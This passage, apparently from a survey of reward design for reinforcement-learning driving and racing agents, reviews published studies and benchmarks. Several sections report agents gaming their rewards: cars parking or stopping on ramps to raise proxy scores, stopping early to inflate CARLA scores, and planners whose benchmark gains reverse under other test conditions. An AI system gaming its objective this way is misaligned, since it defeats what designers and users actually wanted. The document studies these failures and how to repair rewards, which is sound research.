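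Lee and colleagues attribute the extra contact to randomness in the game, which scatters the cars differently in the crowded first corner. The reward weights may also have contributed. Overtaking earns 3 points a metre, so a pass through the whole 60-metre range earns 180. Touching a car at a speed difference of 2 metres a second loses only about 8 points, so a light bump that makes a pass more likely is easily worth the penalty. But the weights were the same on all three tracks, so they can't by themselves explain why Sarthe was different.

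### A good reward or a collection of patches?

For a car alone on the track, these results are strong evidence in favour of progress rewards. Four agents with different designs used them, and all those that raced the clock beat the best available human times. The approach also worked on the Nürburgring Nordschleife, a track with more than 150 corners that was not used to develop it. Sony AI trained GT Sophy for the track, and it lapped in 5:22.975, nearly four seconds faster than the best human. Wurman and colleagues also retrained their agent with reaction delays of up to 250 milliseconds, about as slow as a human's, and it was still faster than the best players at Maggiore, so its advantage did not come only from quick reactions.

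The results don't show that progress is the best possible reward. Nobody knows the fastest possible lap time on these tracks, and the only test of a reward tied more directly to lap time may have been flawed.

Several reward terms were added to correct agents' behaviour. The squared wall penalty was added after agents ground along walls and parked, and the unsporting-collision penalty after they drove timidly. The off-course penalty, by contrast, follows from the rules of the game, which the designers knew from the start. The passing reward came from earlier research on overtaking, and the tyre-slip penalty was meant to help the agent learn car control. In solo driving, two or three additions were enough, and later teams could reuse them with minor changes.

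For races against people, however, the team had no measure of sportsmanship to tell them whether a fix to the reward had worked. They saved thousands of policies during training and used lap times and collision counts to narrow them down. A committee then studied rankings, plots and videos, and test drivers raced the finalists and gave their impressions. If the reward had captured what the team wanted, they could have picked the policy with the highest return. Lee and colleagues also used a standard from outside the reward, accepting only policies with less contact than the champion's worst race.

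One reviewer objected that human expertise had gone into the reward, the training situations, the opponents and the final choice of policy. The team replied, in the exchange published by Nature, that the need for human judgement was one of the project's lessons, since the agent had to follow social norms that nobody had defined precisely. Other researchers have since used language models to write and revise such rewards, but a person or an automated system still has to judge the driving.

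At the start at Sarthe, eight cars accelerate from a standstill into a chicane, and the team tried many variations of the reward before the test drivers accepted the result. For the October race, the team used one policy for the first 2,100 metres and a more competitive one after that. The agent in first place still collided with a human driver in the chicane and dropped to last, but it recovered and won. For the final chicane of the lap, the team had switched off the passing reward and doubled the penalty for leaving the track. The agent still sometimes tried to pass there and was penalised for it.

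## What published driving rewards prefer when checked by hand

The GT Sophy team found many faults in its reward by training agents and watching them race, which is slow. A designer can find some faults with a few lines of arithmetic. Without training any agents, Knox and colleagues calculated the return that published rewards for self-driving cars would each give to a few imagined trips, and compared the results with what people would want.

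### Nineteen papers and eight checks

The sample consists of 19 papers on reinforcement learning for driving. Thirteen were all the group could find at leading robotics and machine-learning venues when the survey began, and six come from respected venues for driving research. The group picked ten of the 19 for close study, arbitrarily by its own account, and wrote to their authors for missing details. It then applied eight checks.

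| Check | Sign of trouble | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe shaping | The reward encourages a way of driving, with no guarantee that the goal stays the same | 13 of 19 rewards included shaping |
| Preference order | A trip that people agree is worse gets the higher return | 7 of 9 |
| Risk tolerance | The reward accepts more crashes than people would | 9 of 9 |
| Learnable loopholes | Trained agents behave badly in a way that the reward encourages | one subtle case |
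| Missing attributes | The reward leaves out something that matters, such as passenger comfort | 10 of 10 |
| Redundant attributes | Two terms measure the same outcome | no count |
| Trial-and-error design | Designers adjust the reward until the agent drives well | 8 of 8 whose authors described the process |
| Incomplete description | The paper omits the reward, discount factor, ending conditions or time step | 9 of 10 |

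Knox and colleagues treat failure on any of the first five as a fault in the reward and failure on the last three as a warning. (An earlier version of the paper counted missing attributes as a warning too.)

### Rewards for how to drive

The first check applies a standard textbook rule, which Knox and colleagues shorten to "specify how to measure outcomes, not how to achieve them". Shaping breaks this rule, but they accept it if the designers use a method with a guarantee, such as potential-based shaping, or argue convincingly that their shaping is safe.

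Deciding what counts as shaping takes judgement, because few papers label it. The group was confident that 13 of the 19 papers used shaping and found two more arguable. The rewards in these papers penalised cars for changing lanes, for steering away from straight ahead, or for having the turn signal on. Such penalties can do harm. A penalty for changing lanes, for example, discourages a car from moving over to give an unpredictable pedestrian more room.

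A fuel-cost term also penalises accelerating out of danger, but it measures something owners care about. If the weights are right, an agent that spends more on fuel to avoid a collision has made a good trade, and it would never accept a collision to save fuel. Nobody cares about distance to the lane centre for its own sake, so an agent that gives up something valuable to stay centred has made the trip worse.

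Eight of the 13 shaped rewards were among the ten that the group studied closely. None of the eight papers separated the shaping from the true reward or discussed a guarantee. Two acknowledged using shaping, and only Jaritz and colleagues, whose reward held rally cars to the middle of the road, described a harmful effect. Only three of the eight reported their trained agents' return. Without that figure, a reader can't tell whether a car that often crashes has learned badly or has learned what the reward encourages.

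### Crashing halfway or staying parked

For the second check, the group compared a trip in which the car drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination with one in which it never leaves its parking space. Under normal circumstances, almost everyone would prefer that the car stay parked.

A driving reward might give one point per metre of progress and subtract C points for a crash, which ends the trip. On a 1,000-metre route, crashing halfway returns 500 − C and staying parked returns 0, so the crash scores higher when C is less than 500. If C is 100, the crashed car finishes 400 points ahead of the parked one, even though the designer may think a penalty that cancels 100 metres of driving is severe.

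Knox and colleagues could do this calculation for nine of the ten rewards, because collisions appeared to be impossible in the tenth study. They assumed no discounting, and usually assumed a one-kilometre route when a paper gave no route length.

| Driving task | Crash halfway | Stay parked | Arrive safely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Town driving in CARLA, 2017 | 501 | 0 | 1,003 |
| Town driving with turn commands, 2018 | 16,900 | 0 | 36,000 |
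| Rally game, 2018 | 532,980 | 0 | 1,065,960 |
| Roundabout, 2019 | 602 | −50 | 1,225 |
| Highway with overtaking, 2019 | 674 | 0 | 1,358 |
| Town driving at a target speed, 2020 | 599 | 25 | 1,200 |
| Town driving with planned manoeuvres, 2020 | 175 | −3,711 | 550 |
| Crossing an intersection, 2018 | −10.1 | −1 | 0.8 |
| Driving through a crowd, 2019 | −2,342 | −120 | −31 |

Only the last two rewards rank parking above crashing. In the 2017 CARLA reward, the term for collision damage is so small that wrecking the car deducts 0.00002 points, which the car earns back in a fiftieth of a millimetre. It loses another 2 points for swerving fully into the other lane. (For the crowd task, the paper prints a crash return of −515.71, but its own formula gives about −2,342, and so do its later results.)

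The group expects that other reasonable assumptions would not change the overall findings, which seems right for most of the seven failures. The target-speed reward, for instance, prefers the crash on any route longer than about 43 metres. The result for the planned-manoeuvre reward is less certain. That reward deducts points when the car's speed differs from a target, which the group fixed at 60 km/h, so a parked car loses about 6,000 points. But the agent adjusts the target itself, and if it first lowered the target almost to zero, a parked car on an empty road would get about 2,300 points, mostly for keeping its distance from other vehicles. That is more than it would get for crashing, but also more than for arriving, which is a different fault.

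### From a tie to kilometres per collision

The two rewards that passed could still tolerate far too many crashes. To measure this, Knox and colleagues offered each reward an imaginary gamble: a trip that succeeds with probability p and otherwise ends in a crash halfway. The indifference point is the value of p at which the gamble and staying parked have the same expected return:

G(parked) = p · G(arrive) + (1 − p) · G(crash),

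where G is the return of a trip. For the intersection reward, that is −1 = 0.8p − 10.1(1 − p), so p is about 0.835.

At that probability, the car completes p/(1 − p), or about five, trips for every trip that ends in a crash. The crashing trip covers half the route. With a route of length L, the distance per collision is therefore

(p/(1 − p) + ½) · L.

The intersection route is about 20 metres long, so under this reward a car scores higher by driving than by staying parked if it crashes less than once every 0.11 kilometres. The crowd reward was the strictest of the nine, with a threshold of 1.02 kilometres.

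For comparison, the group estimated how far American drivers travel per police-reported collision. For drunk drivers aged 16 and 17, it multiplied that age group's collision risk by 37, which gave roughly 2,000 kilometres per collision. Under the strictest of the nine rewards, a car that crashes 2,000 times as often as these teenagers would still be acceptable.

Under the simple progress reward, a car earns one point per metre and loses C points for each crash. It therefore scores the same as a parked car if it crashes once every C metres, whatever the length of the route. Setting that break-even point at the drunk teenager's crash rate would take a penalty of two million points. In the intersection reward, where arriving earns 1 point, the penalty would have to rise from 10 to about 180,000 points to meet the same standard.

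These distances are rough. The human figures cover all kinds of driving, but each metre is much more dangerous at an intersection or in a crowd. The break-even distance also depends on the time limit, because the intersection reward deducts a little at every step, so a parked car keeps losing reward until time runs out. Raising the limit from 20 seconds to the 60 seconds that the same study used for harder scenes lowers the break-even distance from 110 metres to under 50. Corrections of this size are still too small to eliminate a difference of three orders of magnitude.

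Knox and colleagues make an exception for the rally game, which they say nobody should judge by real-world safety standards. Of the other eight rewards, six prefer the crash. Someone designing a racing reward can still use the method by comparing a slow, clean lap with a faster one that risks a crash, as in the earlier examples of break-even crash risk and hackable rewards.

### Loopholes and the remaining checks

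The fourth check starts from bad behaviour observed in a trained agent. The designer estimates the return of the observed trip, then changes the trip just enough to remove the bad behaviour and estimates the return again. If the observed trip scores higher, the reward probably has a loophole.

Knox and colleagues found nothing in the driving papers as blatant as a boat circling in a lagoon. The one loophole they name is rally cars keeping to the middle of the road. They suspect that designers had already caught the worst cases by trial and error. The later paper *CaRL* describes a striking case in which agents trained on a popular shaped reward sometimes learned to wait at green traffic lights. The agents earn reward for matching the ideal speed, which is zero at a red light. Red phases in the simulator are long and green ones short, so a car that waits through a green light soon earns reward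 for standing still again. Many agents eventually stopped doing this, but they still approached green lights unusually slowly.

A reward that designers have tuned by trial and error around one algorithm may work badly elsewhere, and it gives that algorithm an unfair advantage in comparisons. Knox and colleagues accept trial and error when designers are tuning a separate shaping reward, or when watching an agent changes the designers' minds about what they want.

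They also tried to write a few reward terms themselves and had trouble with progress. Suppose one car always stops exactly halfway, while another completes half its trips and doesn't start the rest. Both average half a route, so a progress reward rates them equally, but the researchers would much rather use a ride service that cancels half the time than one that always drops them halfway. A racing team would feel the same about a car that retires from every race at half distance. As a possible way to set weights, the researchers suggest pricing every outcome in money. Some prices already exist, such as the $11.6 million at which the US Department of Transportation valued a statistical life in 2020.

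### Would a heavier penalty stop the car from moving?

The obvious objection to demanding human-level safety from a reward is that a beginner trained with a realistic collision penalty would learn not to drive at all, which is the parked-car problem described earlier.

Knox and colleagues reply that designers can start training from a policy that already drives reasonably well, or use shaping openly. With shaping, the true reward includes the penalty people would want, but training starts with a much smaller one and raises it as the car improves. Shaping ends when the penalty reaches its true value, and the best policies are then those of the true reward. Knox and colleagues also argue that a permanently lenient penalty doesn't solve the problem, because the size of penalty a car can tolerate depends on how well it currently drives, and the definition of the task shouldn't change with the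 driver's skill.

This separates two questions that designers often answer with a single number, but the group didn't test it. Under the simple progress reward, a beginner that crashes every 50 metres breaks even at a penalty of 50 points. To reach two million, the penalty would have to grow 40,000-fold, and if it grew faster than the car improved, the car would park. Nangue Tasse and colleagues tried a growing penalty on a simulated robot, at a far smaller scale, and it reduced failures, which is encouraging. Knox and colleagues leave to future work a demonstration using a reward that passes their checks.

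### What the arithmetic can't settle

A reward that ranks crashing above parking won't necessarily produce a car that crashes. In all nine cases, arriving safely had the highest return of the three trips, so an agent that can drive safely has an incentive to do so. The ranking of crashing and parking matters when the agent can't drive safely, for example early in training or in traffic beyond its ability. A real agent also keeps making decisions during a trip, so a car that set out on a risky one can still brake in front of an obstacle, and it would usually earn more by braking.

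Knox and colleagues leave discounting out of the comparison because they regard it as part of the learning method, not the task, but the agents in nearly all the papers were trained with it. On the same one-kilometre route, at 60 km/h with ten decisions a second and γ = 0.99, a crash halfway is 300 steps from the start, so only 5% of its penalty counts there. The penalty needed to make parking the better choice rises from 500 points to about 3,200. A reward can therefore pass the undiscounted check but fail when the discounting used in training is included.

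Checking a reward by hand also covers only the trips that someone has thought of. OpenAI's team could easily have compared the return of a boat that races with that of a boat that circles, but only after imagining the circling. Even if a reward passes every check, the available algorithms may still fail to learn to drive from it.

### Driving rewards since the survey

*A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner, 2024) sorted the terms of published driving rewards into safety, progress, comfort and traffic rules, and found many of the same weaknesses. Many rewards deduct the same amount for a slow scrape as for hitting a pedestrian at speed. Some progress terms reward a car for driving away from its destination. Most rewards simply add up their terms, several leave out comfort, and none adapts to the driving context.

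The review also describes a car that crashes into an obstacle blocking its way because the penalty for waiting is larger. The roundabout reward in the table above has this flaw. It deducts 0.1 points every tenth of a second and 10 points for a collision, so a ten-second wait loses as many points as a crash.

Abouelazm and colleagues found only the eight manual checks for testing a reward. They consider these hard to apply and argue that looking for unintended incentives by hand is impractical in a domain as complex as driving. They suggest building on software that generates dangerous scenarios automatically. Their review catalogues reward terms but doesn't recalculate returns, so it can't show whether fewer rewards now prefer the crash.

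In a follow-up, *Balancing Progress and Safety*, Abouelazm, Michel and colleagues (2025) tried to fix the waiting problem. They added a penalty for risky closeness to other vehicles and obstacles, and stopped penalising cars that run out of time. At simulated intersections without traffic lights, the share of trials ending in a collision fell from 35.5% to 19.6% in the lightest traffic tested, and from 62.7% to 38.8% in the heaviest. However, more cars left the road, with the share rising from 0.2% to 7.3% in the lightest traffic. The waiting problem also partly remains. With the printed weights, a stationary car still loses an eighth of a point per step for missing its target speed so, ignoring discounting, it loses as much by waiting 200 steps as it would in the gentlest possible collision.

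Recent papers still use shaped sums as rewards. *Kinematics-Aware Latent World Models for Data-Efficient Autonomous Driving* (2026) sums progress along the lane, speed, a penalty for leaving the lane centre, and rewards or penalties at the end of the trip. Progress and speed largely measure the same thing, so this reward would get a redundancy warning and also fail the shaping check. *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (2026) trains one driving policy on a reward with terms only for reaching the goal, collisions and leaving the road, and another on a reward with nearly all the usual extra terms. The second reward also weights collisions six times as heavily, so the extra terms aren't the only difference.

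Other researchers no longer write every reward term by hand. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning-Based Motion Planning for Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes one system in which a language model drafts and revises the reward, and another that learns a reward from comparisons between pairs of driving scenes. Knox and colleagues say that all their checks except the one for trial-and-error design can also help evaluate learned rewards, because the checks don't depend on where a reward came from.

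The clearest change is in *CaRL*, whose only positive reward is the percentage of the route completed. *CaRL* aims to reward what the car should do, not how, and caps the total at 100 points so that no loop can earn more. This deals with much of the first and fourth checks, but the reward deliberately fails the second. A collision ends the trip and deducts only one point, because a larger penalty might punish a beginner for starting to drive. Crashing halfway therefore returns about 49 points, while staying parked returns none. On a one-kilometre route, a car that crashed after ten metres would break even.

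The benchmark that *CaRL* uses also ranks a car that crashes partway above one that stays parked. Its driving score multiplies the percentage of the route completed by a factor that shrinks with every infraction. A parked car therefore scores zero, and a car that crashes halfway scores above zero unless the factor falls to zero.

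## What happened when driving agents were trained on progress rewards

Checking a reward by hand shows which trips it ranks highest, but not what an agent will learn from it. To find out, several groups have trained agents in simulated road traffic, in one case with deliberately faulty rewards. Most of these experiments rewarded agents mainly for speed or for distance along a route, much as in racing.

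### A car that wouldn't merge

*The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) used a traffic simulation in which a learned policy controls a few autonomous cars and a standard model of human driving controls the rest. In one road layout, cars merge from a ramp onto a highway, and in the other, four lanes narrow to two and then to one. The policy chooses each autonomous car's acceleration based on the position and speed of that car and of the cars directly ahead and behind. The true objective is short commutes with little acceleration.

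The group trained policies on four faulty versions of this objective, using neural networks of very different sizes. They measured how well each policy met the true objective.

| Proxy reward | Did true performance fall as networks grew? | Was there a sudden drop? |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty for acceleration too small | No | No |
| Penalty for changing lanes too small | Yes | Yes |
| Average speed in place of commute time | Yes | Yes |
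| Speed measured only near the merge | Yes | Yes |

The reward was average speed, a seemingly harmless substitute for commute time. Small networks trained on it learned to merge, which slowed the highway traffic a little. Larger networks stopped the autonomous cars on the ramp and never let them merge.

An example with invented numbers shows why this raises the proxy reward. Suppose 20 cars are on the highway and one is on the ramp. If the ramp car merges, the 20 drive at 28 metres a second and it averages 20, for a mean speed of 27.6. If it stays stationary on the ramp, the others drive at 30 and the mean speed is 28.6. Over a kilometre, merging gives a mean travel time of 36 seconds, but if the ramp car waits for ten minutes, the mean exceeds 60. One stationary car among 21 can lower the mean speed only slightly, while the mean travel time keeps rising for as long as that car waits.

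In the three harmful cases, the proxy reward rose quickly and the true reward fell quickly once the network passed a certain size. Results from smaller networks showed little sign of this change, so a designer who extrapolated from them would not have predicted it.

Pan and colleagues tested other ways of making an agent more capable. When they let the traffic policy choose its accelerations more precisely, the proxy reward stayed about the same and the true reward fell. They tested longer training on the Atari game Riverraid, not on traffic, and found that the proxy and true rewards rose together at first, and then the true reward declined. Larger networks caused no such decline in that game, so different kinds of capability don't always have the same effect.

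Across all the group's simulations, five of nine proxies led to worse true performance as networks grew. The group designed the proxies to be wrong, so this result doesn't show how often an ordinary driving reward fails this way.

### Why a good correlation fails

Designers usually choose a proxy because it correlates with the true objective in the behaviour they have in mind. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) defines a proxy as reasonable if the proxy and true rewards have a positive correlation r over situations and actions sampled from a base policy, such as a model of ordinary human driving. The proxy is hackable if a policy that maximises it does worse on the true objective than the base policy. Far more proxies are reasonable in this sense than are unhackable in the strict sense of Skalse and colleagues.

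Average speed passes the test in the merging simulation because higher speeds go with shorter commutes when the autonomous cars drive like people. Pan and colleagues had made the same substitution and found a negative correlation between the proxy and the true objective, but they measured it over whole runs of policies they had trained. The correlation can therefore depend on how the cars drive.

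Human drivers almost never stop on a ramp indefinitely, so a sample of human-like driving shows very little about what happens when a car does. Stopping there earns a high proxy reward, so training an agent to maximise average speed encourages it to stop, even though the correlation that justified the proxy no longer holds in that situation.

Laidlaw and colleagues therefore deduct a penalty for departing from the base policy. The agent maximises

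proxy return − λ√χ²,

where χ² measures how differently the two policies spend their time. If μ is the discounted share of time that the agent spends in a given situation taking a given action, and μ_base is the share for the base policy, then

χ² = Σ μ²/μ_base − 1,

summed over all situations and actions. The weight is λ = σ√(1−r²), where σ is the standard deviation of the proxy reward under the base policy. A stronger correlation therefore needs a smaller penalty. The group proved that if the gain in proxy return exceeds this penalty, the true return also improves on the base policy.

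Suppose a car is either stopped on the ramp or not, and the base policy stops there 0.1% of the time. With r = 0.8, the penalty is about 0.02 standard deviations of proxy reward for an agent that stops there twice as often, but about 9.5 for one that stops there 50% of the time.

The group tested this in the merging simulation, taking the median of five training runs.

| Policy | True reward, in thousands (higher is better) |
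|---|---|
| Human-like base policy | −2.28 |
| Trained on speed alone | −57.38 |
| Speed, with the usual penalty on differences in action choices | −1.33 |
| Speed, with the χ² penalty on situations and actions | −1.15 |
| Trained on the true reward | −0.93 |

Training on speed alone produced a result 25 times worse than human-like driving. With the χ² penalty, the same proxy achieved about 84% of the improvement from training on the true reward. The simpler penalty on action choices worked nearly as well in traffic, but it failed to improve on the base policy in a simulation of blood glucose control, where slightly smaller insulin doses at each decision added up to dangerous glucose levels.

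However, these results use the penalty weight that scored best on the true reward for each method. A designer who can't measure the true reward can't choose the weight that way or calculate r for the formula. The method also needs a base policy worth staying close to. In racing, the method might stop an agent from finding the lines that made the Gran Turismo agents faster than any human.

### Route completion against a sum of terms

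The rewards in these traffic experiments were wrong by design. *CaRL* compares two rewards that were both meant to produce good driving in CARLA. One comes from Roach, a popular learned planner. It adds up scores for how closely the car's speed, position and heading match values that handwritten rules prescribe. The other is the paper's own route-completion reward:

r = (percentage of the route completed in this step) × p₁ × p₂ × … − T.

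Each factor p is 1 when the car drives properly and drops towards 0 when it breaks a rule. T is the one-point deduction for a collision or running a red light. For example, a car might complete 0.1% of the route while driving 4 km/h over the limit and heading for a collision within a second. Each of these faults has a factor of 0.5, so the car earns 0.025 points instead of 0.1. It can't earn the rest later, because each stretch of road counts only once.

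Some penalties last beyond the violation. The factor for a near-collision applies for the next 500 steps, so in principle a car could stop and wait for the penalty to expire. But with the team's discount factor of 0.99, a reward 500 steps away counts for less than 1% of its value, so on a long route the car does better to keep driving at half reward.

The team trained agents on each reward with two mini-batch sizes. A mini-batch is the set of recorded decisions that the algorithm averages over for one update of the network. Large mini-batches matter because they let many simulators collect data in parallel. The table gives the mean and standard deviation of driving scores, out of 100, across five training runs.

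| Reward | Mini-batch of 256 | Mini-batch of 1,024 |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of terms (Roach) | 34 ± 7 | 2 ± 2 |
| Route completion | 21 ± 11 | 38 ± 3 |

With the larger mini-batch, agents trained on the summed reward got stuck standing still on many routes, collecting good scores for position and heading. By the end of training they had begun to accelerate but couldn't steer. The team suspects that averaging over more decisions removes random variation that would otherwise help an agent get out of behavior like this.

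Suppose a reward sums three terms, for speed, position and heading, each giving up to one point per step. A car parked in the right position and facing the right way gets 2 points per step, for a discounted total of 200 at γ = 0.99. A beginner who drives perfectly for 50 steps and then crashes gets 3 points per step, for a discounted total of about 118, and so would get more by staying parked. Under the route-completion reward, a parked car gets nothing.

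If we compare each reward at its better mini-batch size, route completion wins by only 38 to 34, which is within the variation between runs. Its main advantage is that training can grow. With 300 million decisions and a mini-batch of 16,384, the score reached 64, against 31 for a similar agent with 10 million decisions and a mini-batch of 1,024. (The smaller run scored below 38 because the team had meanwhile given the agent a wider view and removed most of the route markings it had relied on.)

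The published version of Roach scored 22 on the same benchmark, but the reward accounts for only part of the 42-point gap, because better training settings alone raised the summed reward's score by about 12 points. The direct comparison also stops at a mini-batch of 1,024. The summed reward failed when training was scaled up with larger mini-batches, but the comparison doesn't establish whether it could have used more data with small ones. A handwritten planner still did best, scoring 73, though it had advance information about which hazards would appear.

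The team then moved to nuPlan, which replays 15-second scenes from real traffic, and had to change the reward. A car could complete its route before the scene ended, and after that a crash would not reduce its reward. Agents drove aggressively to make early progress. The team added a constant bonus for every step without a collision or other event that ended the run, and gave it 60% of the total weight. A car that stands still safely for the whole scene therefore gets 60 of the 100 available points, so this version is only partly a progress reward. Agents trained with it scored 91.3 in replayed traffic and 90.6 in traffic that reacts to the car, compared with 89.6 and 82.7 for the best earlier planner that relied purely on learning.

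### Self-play with randomised rewards

Gigaflow (Cusumano-Towner and colleagues, 2025) trains on far more data. It uses self-play, in which copies of one policy control all the road users in a simulation and learn from each other's behaviour. As the policy improves, so does the traffic around it, which *TerraZero* (2026) describes as an automatic curriculum. *SHRED* (2026) notes that a single network controls the cars, pedestrians and cyclists.

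The designers varied the reward weights widely during training and gave them to the policy as part of its input. The policy learned a range of driving styles, and after training the designers could search for the weights that worked best. According to *CaRL*, this produces a strong driver but probably needs more data, because the network has to learn many policies at once.

*What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* reports that the policy drove more than 3 million simulated kilometres between incidents, counting both collisions and departures from the road. It also describes an attempt to reproduce the approach with other software, but the attempt did not reach the same performance.

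The figure comes from traffic made up of copies of the policy, which had learned to drive among one another. Human drivers may be harder to predict. *SPACeR* (2025) warns that policies trained only to maximise reward can diverge from human behaviour and fail to coordinate safely with people. But Gigaflow did well in traffic it hadn't trained with. It scored 93.8 in nuPlan's reactive traffic, slightly above the 93.1 that *CaRL* reports for its version tuned for that benchmark.

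Gigaflow needed a trillion training samples and the tuned version of CaRL needed a billion. These counts are only roughly comparable, because Gigaflow counts a separate sample for every road user at each moment. Gigaflow's simulator is also so fast that the two systems needed similar amounts of computing.

Even with randomised weights, someone has to decide later how heavily to penalise a collision. If designers choose the weights that score best on a benchmark, they are using the benchmark as the proxy.

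### Stopping early to raise a CARLA score

CARLA's driving score is route completion multiplied by a penalty factor for each infraction, and on long routes these factors quickly reduce the score to almost zero. *CaRL* simulated a car that faces 90 hazards, handles each correctly 84% of the time, and has its score multiplied by 0.65 after each failure. Although the car always completed the route, its average score was 0.6 out of 100.

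The same car could do much better by giving up. Each hazard multiplies its expected score by 0.84 + 0.16 × 0.65 = 0.944. If the hazards are evenly spaced, its expected score after n of them is

100 × (n/90) × 0.944ⁿ.

This peaks at n = 17, with a score of about 7.1. The car therefore gets about twelve times as many points by stopping after less than a fifth of the route.

In *Hidden Biases of End-to-End Driving Datasets*, Zimmerlin, Beißwenger and colleagues (2024) identified this flaw and proposed a change to the score. Their system came second in the sensor-based part of the 2024 CARLA challenge with 5.6 points, completing an average of 11.8% of each route. The winner scored 6.9 and completed 18.1%. The score gave teams little reason to drive further, but such low completion rates don't prove that anyone stopped a car deliberately, since cars also get stuck.

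*PlanT 2.0* (2025) points out that a car that commits infractions at a constant rate can lose points by completing more of the route, and uses a normalised score for long routes. According to *Collision-Aware Vision-Language Learning for End-to-End Driving with Multimodal Infraction Datasets* (2026), the revised penalty in version 2.1 of the CARLA leaderboard strongly rewards finishing.

*Safety2Drive* (2025) gives a formula that removes the problem for a car with a steady infraction rate. It multiplies route completion by

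1 / (1 + Σ c × number of infractions),

where c depends on the type of infraction and is 0.7 for hitting another vehicle. If the car in the example hits a vehicle at each hazard it fails, it has about 14.4 collisions over the full route and scores 9.0. Stopping after 17 hazards would give 6.5. At a steady rate, driving further always raises this score.

Stopping can still help when the danger lies ahead. A car that has completed 95% of the route without an infraction scores 95 if it stops. If it finishes, it scores 100 without a collision and 59 with one. It should therefore stop if the risk of hitting a vehicle on the last stretch is more than about 12%.

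### Planners tuned on NAVSIM scores

NAVSIM is a benchmark that tests plans without letting the car drive on from the result. The planner receives a recorded scene and produces a four-second plan, a simulated controller follows it, and the other vehicles repeat their recorded movements. This is an open-loop test. In a closed-loop test, the planner has to keep responding to the situations that its earlier plans create. NAVSIM's original score is

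(no collision) × (stays on the road) × (5 × progress + 5 × time to collision + 2 × comfort) / 12,

with every term between 0 and 1. The paper that introduced the benchmark, *NAVSIM* (2024), reports that this score agreed better with closed-loop results than an older open-loop score did.

Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?*, compared the rankings of eight published planners on NAVSIM and on Bench2Drive, a closed-loop test in CARLA. The rank correlation was 0.90, where 1 would mean identical rankings. Among NAVSIM's individual terms, progress correlated most strongly with the closed-loop score (0.83), well above collision avoidance (0.45). Nearly all the planners avoided collisions at least 98% of the time, so their scores on that term differed little.

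SafeDrive, a planner with the best safety results on NAVSIM, ranked third there but fifth in the closed-loop test. Wang and colleagues say it drove too cautiously and was penalized for being slow. This is doubtful because, in their own data, two planners with lower progress scores did better than SafeDrive in the closed-loop test. The version of the test that Wang and colleagues used also records slow driving separately from the main score.

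A high correlation across existing planners also doesn't show that training a planner on the score improves its driving. Zhu, Qu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *When the Score Becomes the Target* by comparing five planners before and after developers optimised them for NAVSIM-style scores. Four were optimised by reinforcement learning, and the fifth, TOAD, by searching for high-scoring plans while driving. Each planner drove for four seconds in each of 288 difficult scenes, making a new plan every half second.

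The group ran the test in two ways. In one, a controller steered a simple model of a car along the plan, as in NAVSIM. In the other, called playback, the simulator moved the car exactly as planned. The table gives the closed-loop score before and after optimisation.

| Planner | Controller follows the plan | Exact playback |
|---|---|---|
| ReCogDrive, smaller version | 0.580 → 0.798 | 0.688 → 0.452 |
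| ReCogDrive, larger version | 0.628 → 0.786 | 0.690 → 0.490 |
| Qwen-Drive | 0.697 → 0.834 | 0.787 → 0.398 |
| NoRD | 0.462 → 0.648 | 0.516 → 0.672 |
| TOAD | 0.843 → 0.916 | 0.761 → 0.854 |

All five agents improved with the controller, but three got much worse under playback. After optimisation, Qwen-Drive left the road in 111 playback runs, up from 26. With the controller, its off-road runs fell from 66 to 27.

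In an earlier set of playback runs, most of Qwen-Drive's plans after optimisation included slowing down. But each new plan typically raised the speed that the previous plan had set for the same moment, by about 2.2 metres a second on average, so the car kept postponing the slowdown. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the controller may smooth out faults that playback exposes in the plans, although they haven't isolated the cause.

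A physical car can't follow a plan exactly, so the controller is probably the more realistic of the two. NAVSIM also uses this kind of controller to calculate the score. The gains of three planners therefore depended on the conditions for which developers had optimised them.

The two exceptions fit the idea that staying close to familiar behaviour helps. NoRD can choose only from a fixed set of trajectories derived from human driving, and TOAD has a penalty that anchors its search. But Qwen-Drive's training also rewarded it for staying near the recorded human trajectory, and its gain still reversed. NoRD also started out weakest, so it had more room to improve.

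### Few terms or many

Farama Foundation's *Rewards*, a documentation page for the driving simulator highway-env, argues for rewards with as few terms as possible. Most of its environments use only speed and collisions:

r = a × (v − v_min)/(v_max − v_min) − b × (1 if the car collides).

The page gives the example of following distance, which doesn't need its own reward because the car in front could brake at any time, and an agent trained to avoid collisions will learn to leave room. This works only if cars in the simulator sometimes brake hard. If they don't, the agent isn't penalized for following closely and may never learn to keep its distance. A reward with fewer terms therefore depends more on how realistic the simulator is.

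*CaRL*'s main objection to detailed rewards is that handwritten rules can limit the agent. Roach's reward encourages speeds of at most 6 metres a second, while other traffic in the benchmark can travel at 22. Its rules also fix where the car must change lanes. An agent sometimes had to stop on a highway and wait for a gap at the prescribed spot, but it often failed to stop and collided with another car.

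However, the *CaRL* reward isn't especially short. In CARLA it has six conditions that end an episode and five factors that reduce progress, including one for distance from the lane centre. The team found that without this factor, the agent still learned to drive but ignored lanes. The reward's advantage over Roach's may come more from multiplying its terms than from how many it has, since a car that makes no progress can't earn points for anything else.

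A reward can also have too few terms. The *CaRL* paper discusses an earlier system that penalised only collisions and leaving the road. In traffic that reacts to the car, the best policy under that reward is to stay parked. The system still learned to drive because it also imitated human drivers.

NAVSIM's original score gives no weight to driving in the correct direction. Zhu and colleagues constructed 42 pairs of plans that were nearly identical on the scored terms, but one plan in each pair drove against the direction of traffic, for an average of 8.8 metres. The average difference in score was 0.00002. After optimisation, both versions of ReCogDrive scored higher but complied with the driving direction less often.

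The second version of NAVSIM adds driving direction, lane keeping and a stricter comfort test to the score. In its official test, ReCogDrive and Qwen-Drive still made more progress and stayed on the road more often after optimisation, but their comfort scores fell sharply and their overall scores did not clearly change. The added terms revealed a trade-off that the first version's score had missed. Neither planner had been trained for the new version, though, so the result doesn't show what they would have learned from it.

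The *CaRL* team also trained agents on a more detailed reward, with mixed results. For nuPlan, they replaced most of the multiplied penalties with a weighted sum that matched the benchmark's own formula, and doubled the training data. Scores rose by about 2.5 points, enough to beat the best handwritten planner in both kinds of traffic. In preliminary CARLA experiments, the same kind of reward made driving worse because agents again learned to stand still. The team attributes the difference to the starting conditions. A nuPlan scene begins with the car already moving at the recorded human driver's speed, so an untrained agent can't avoid driving.

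## How a reward can be tested and repaired

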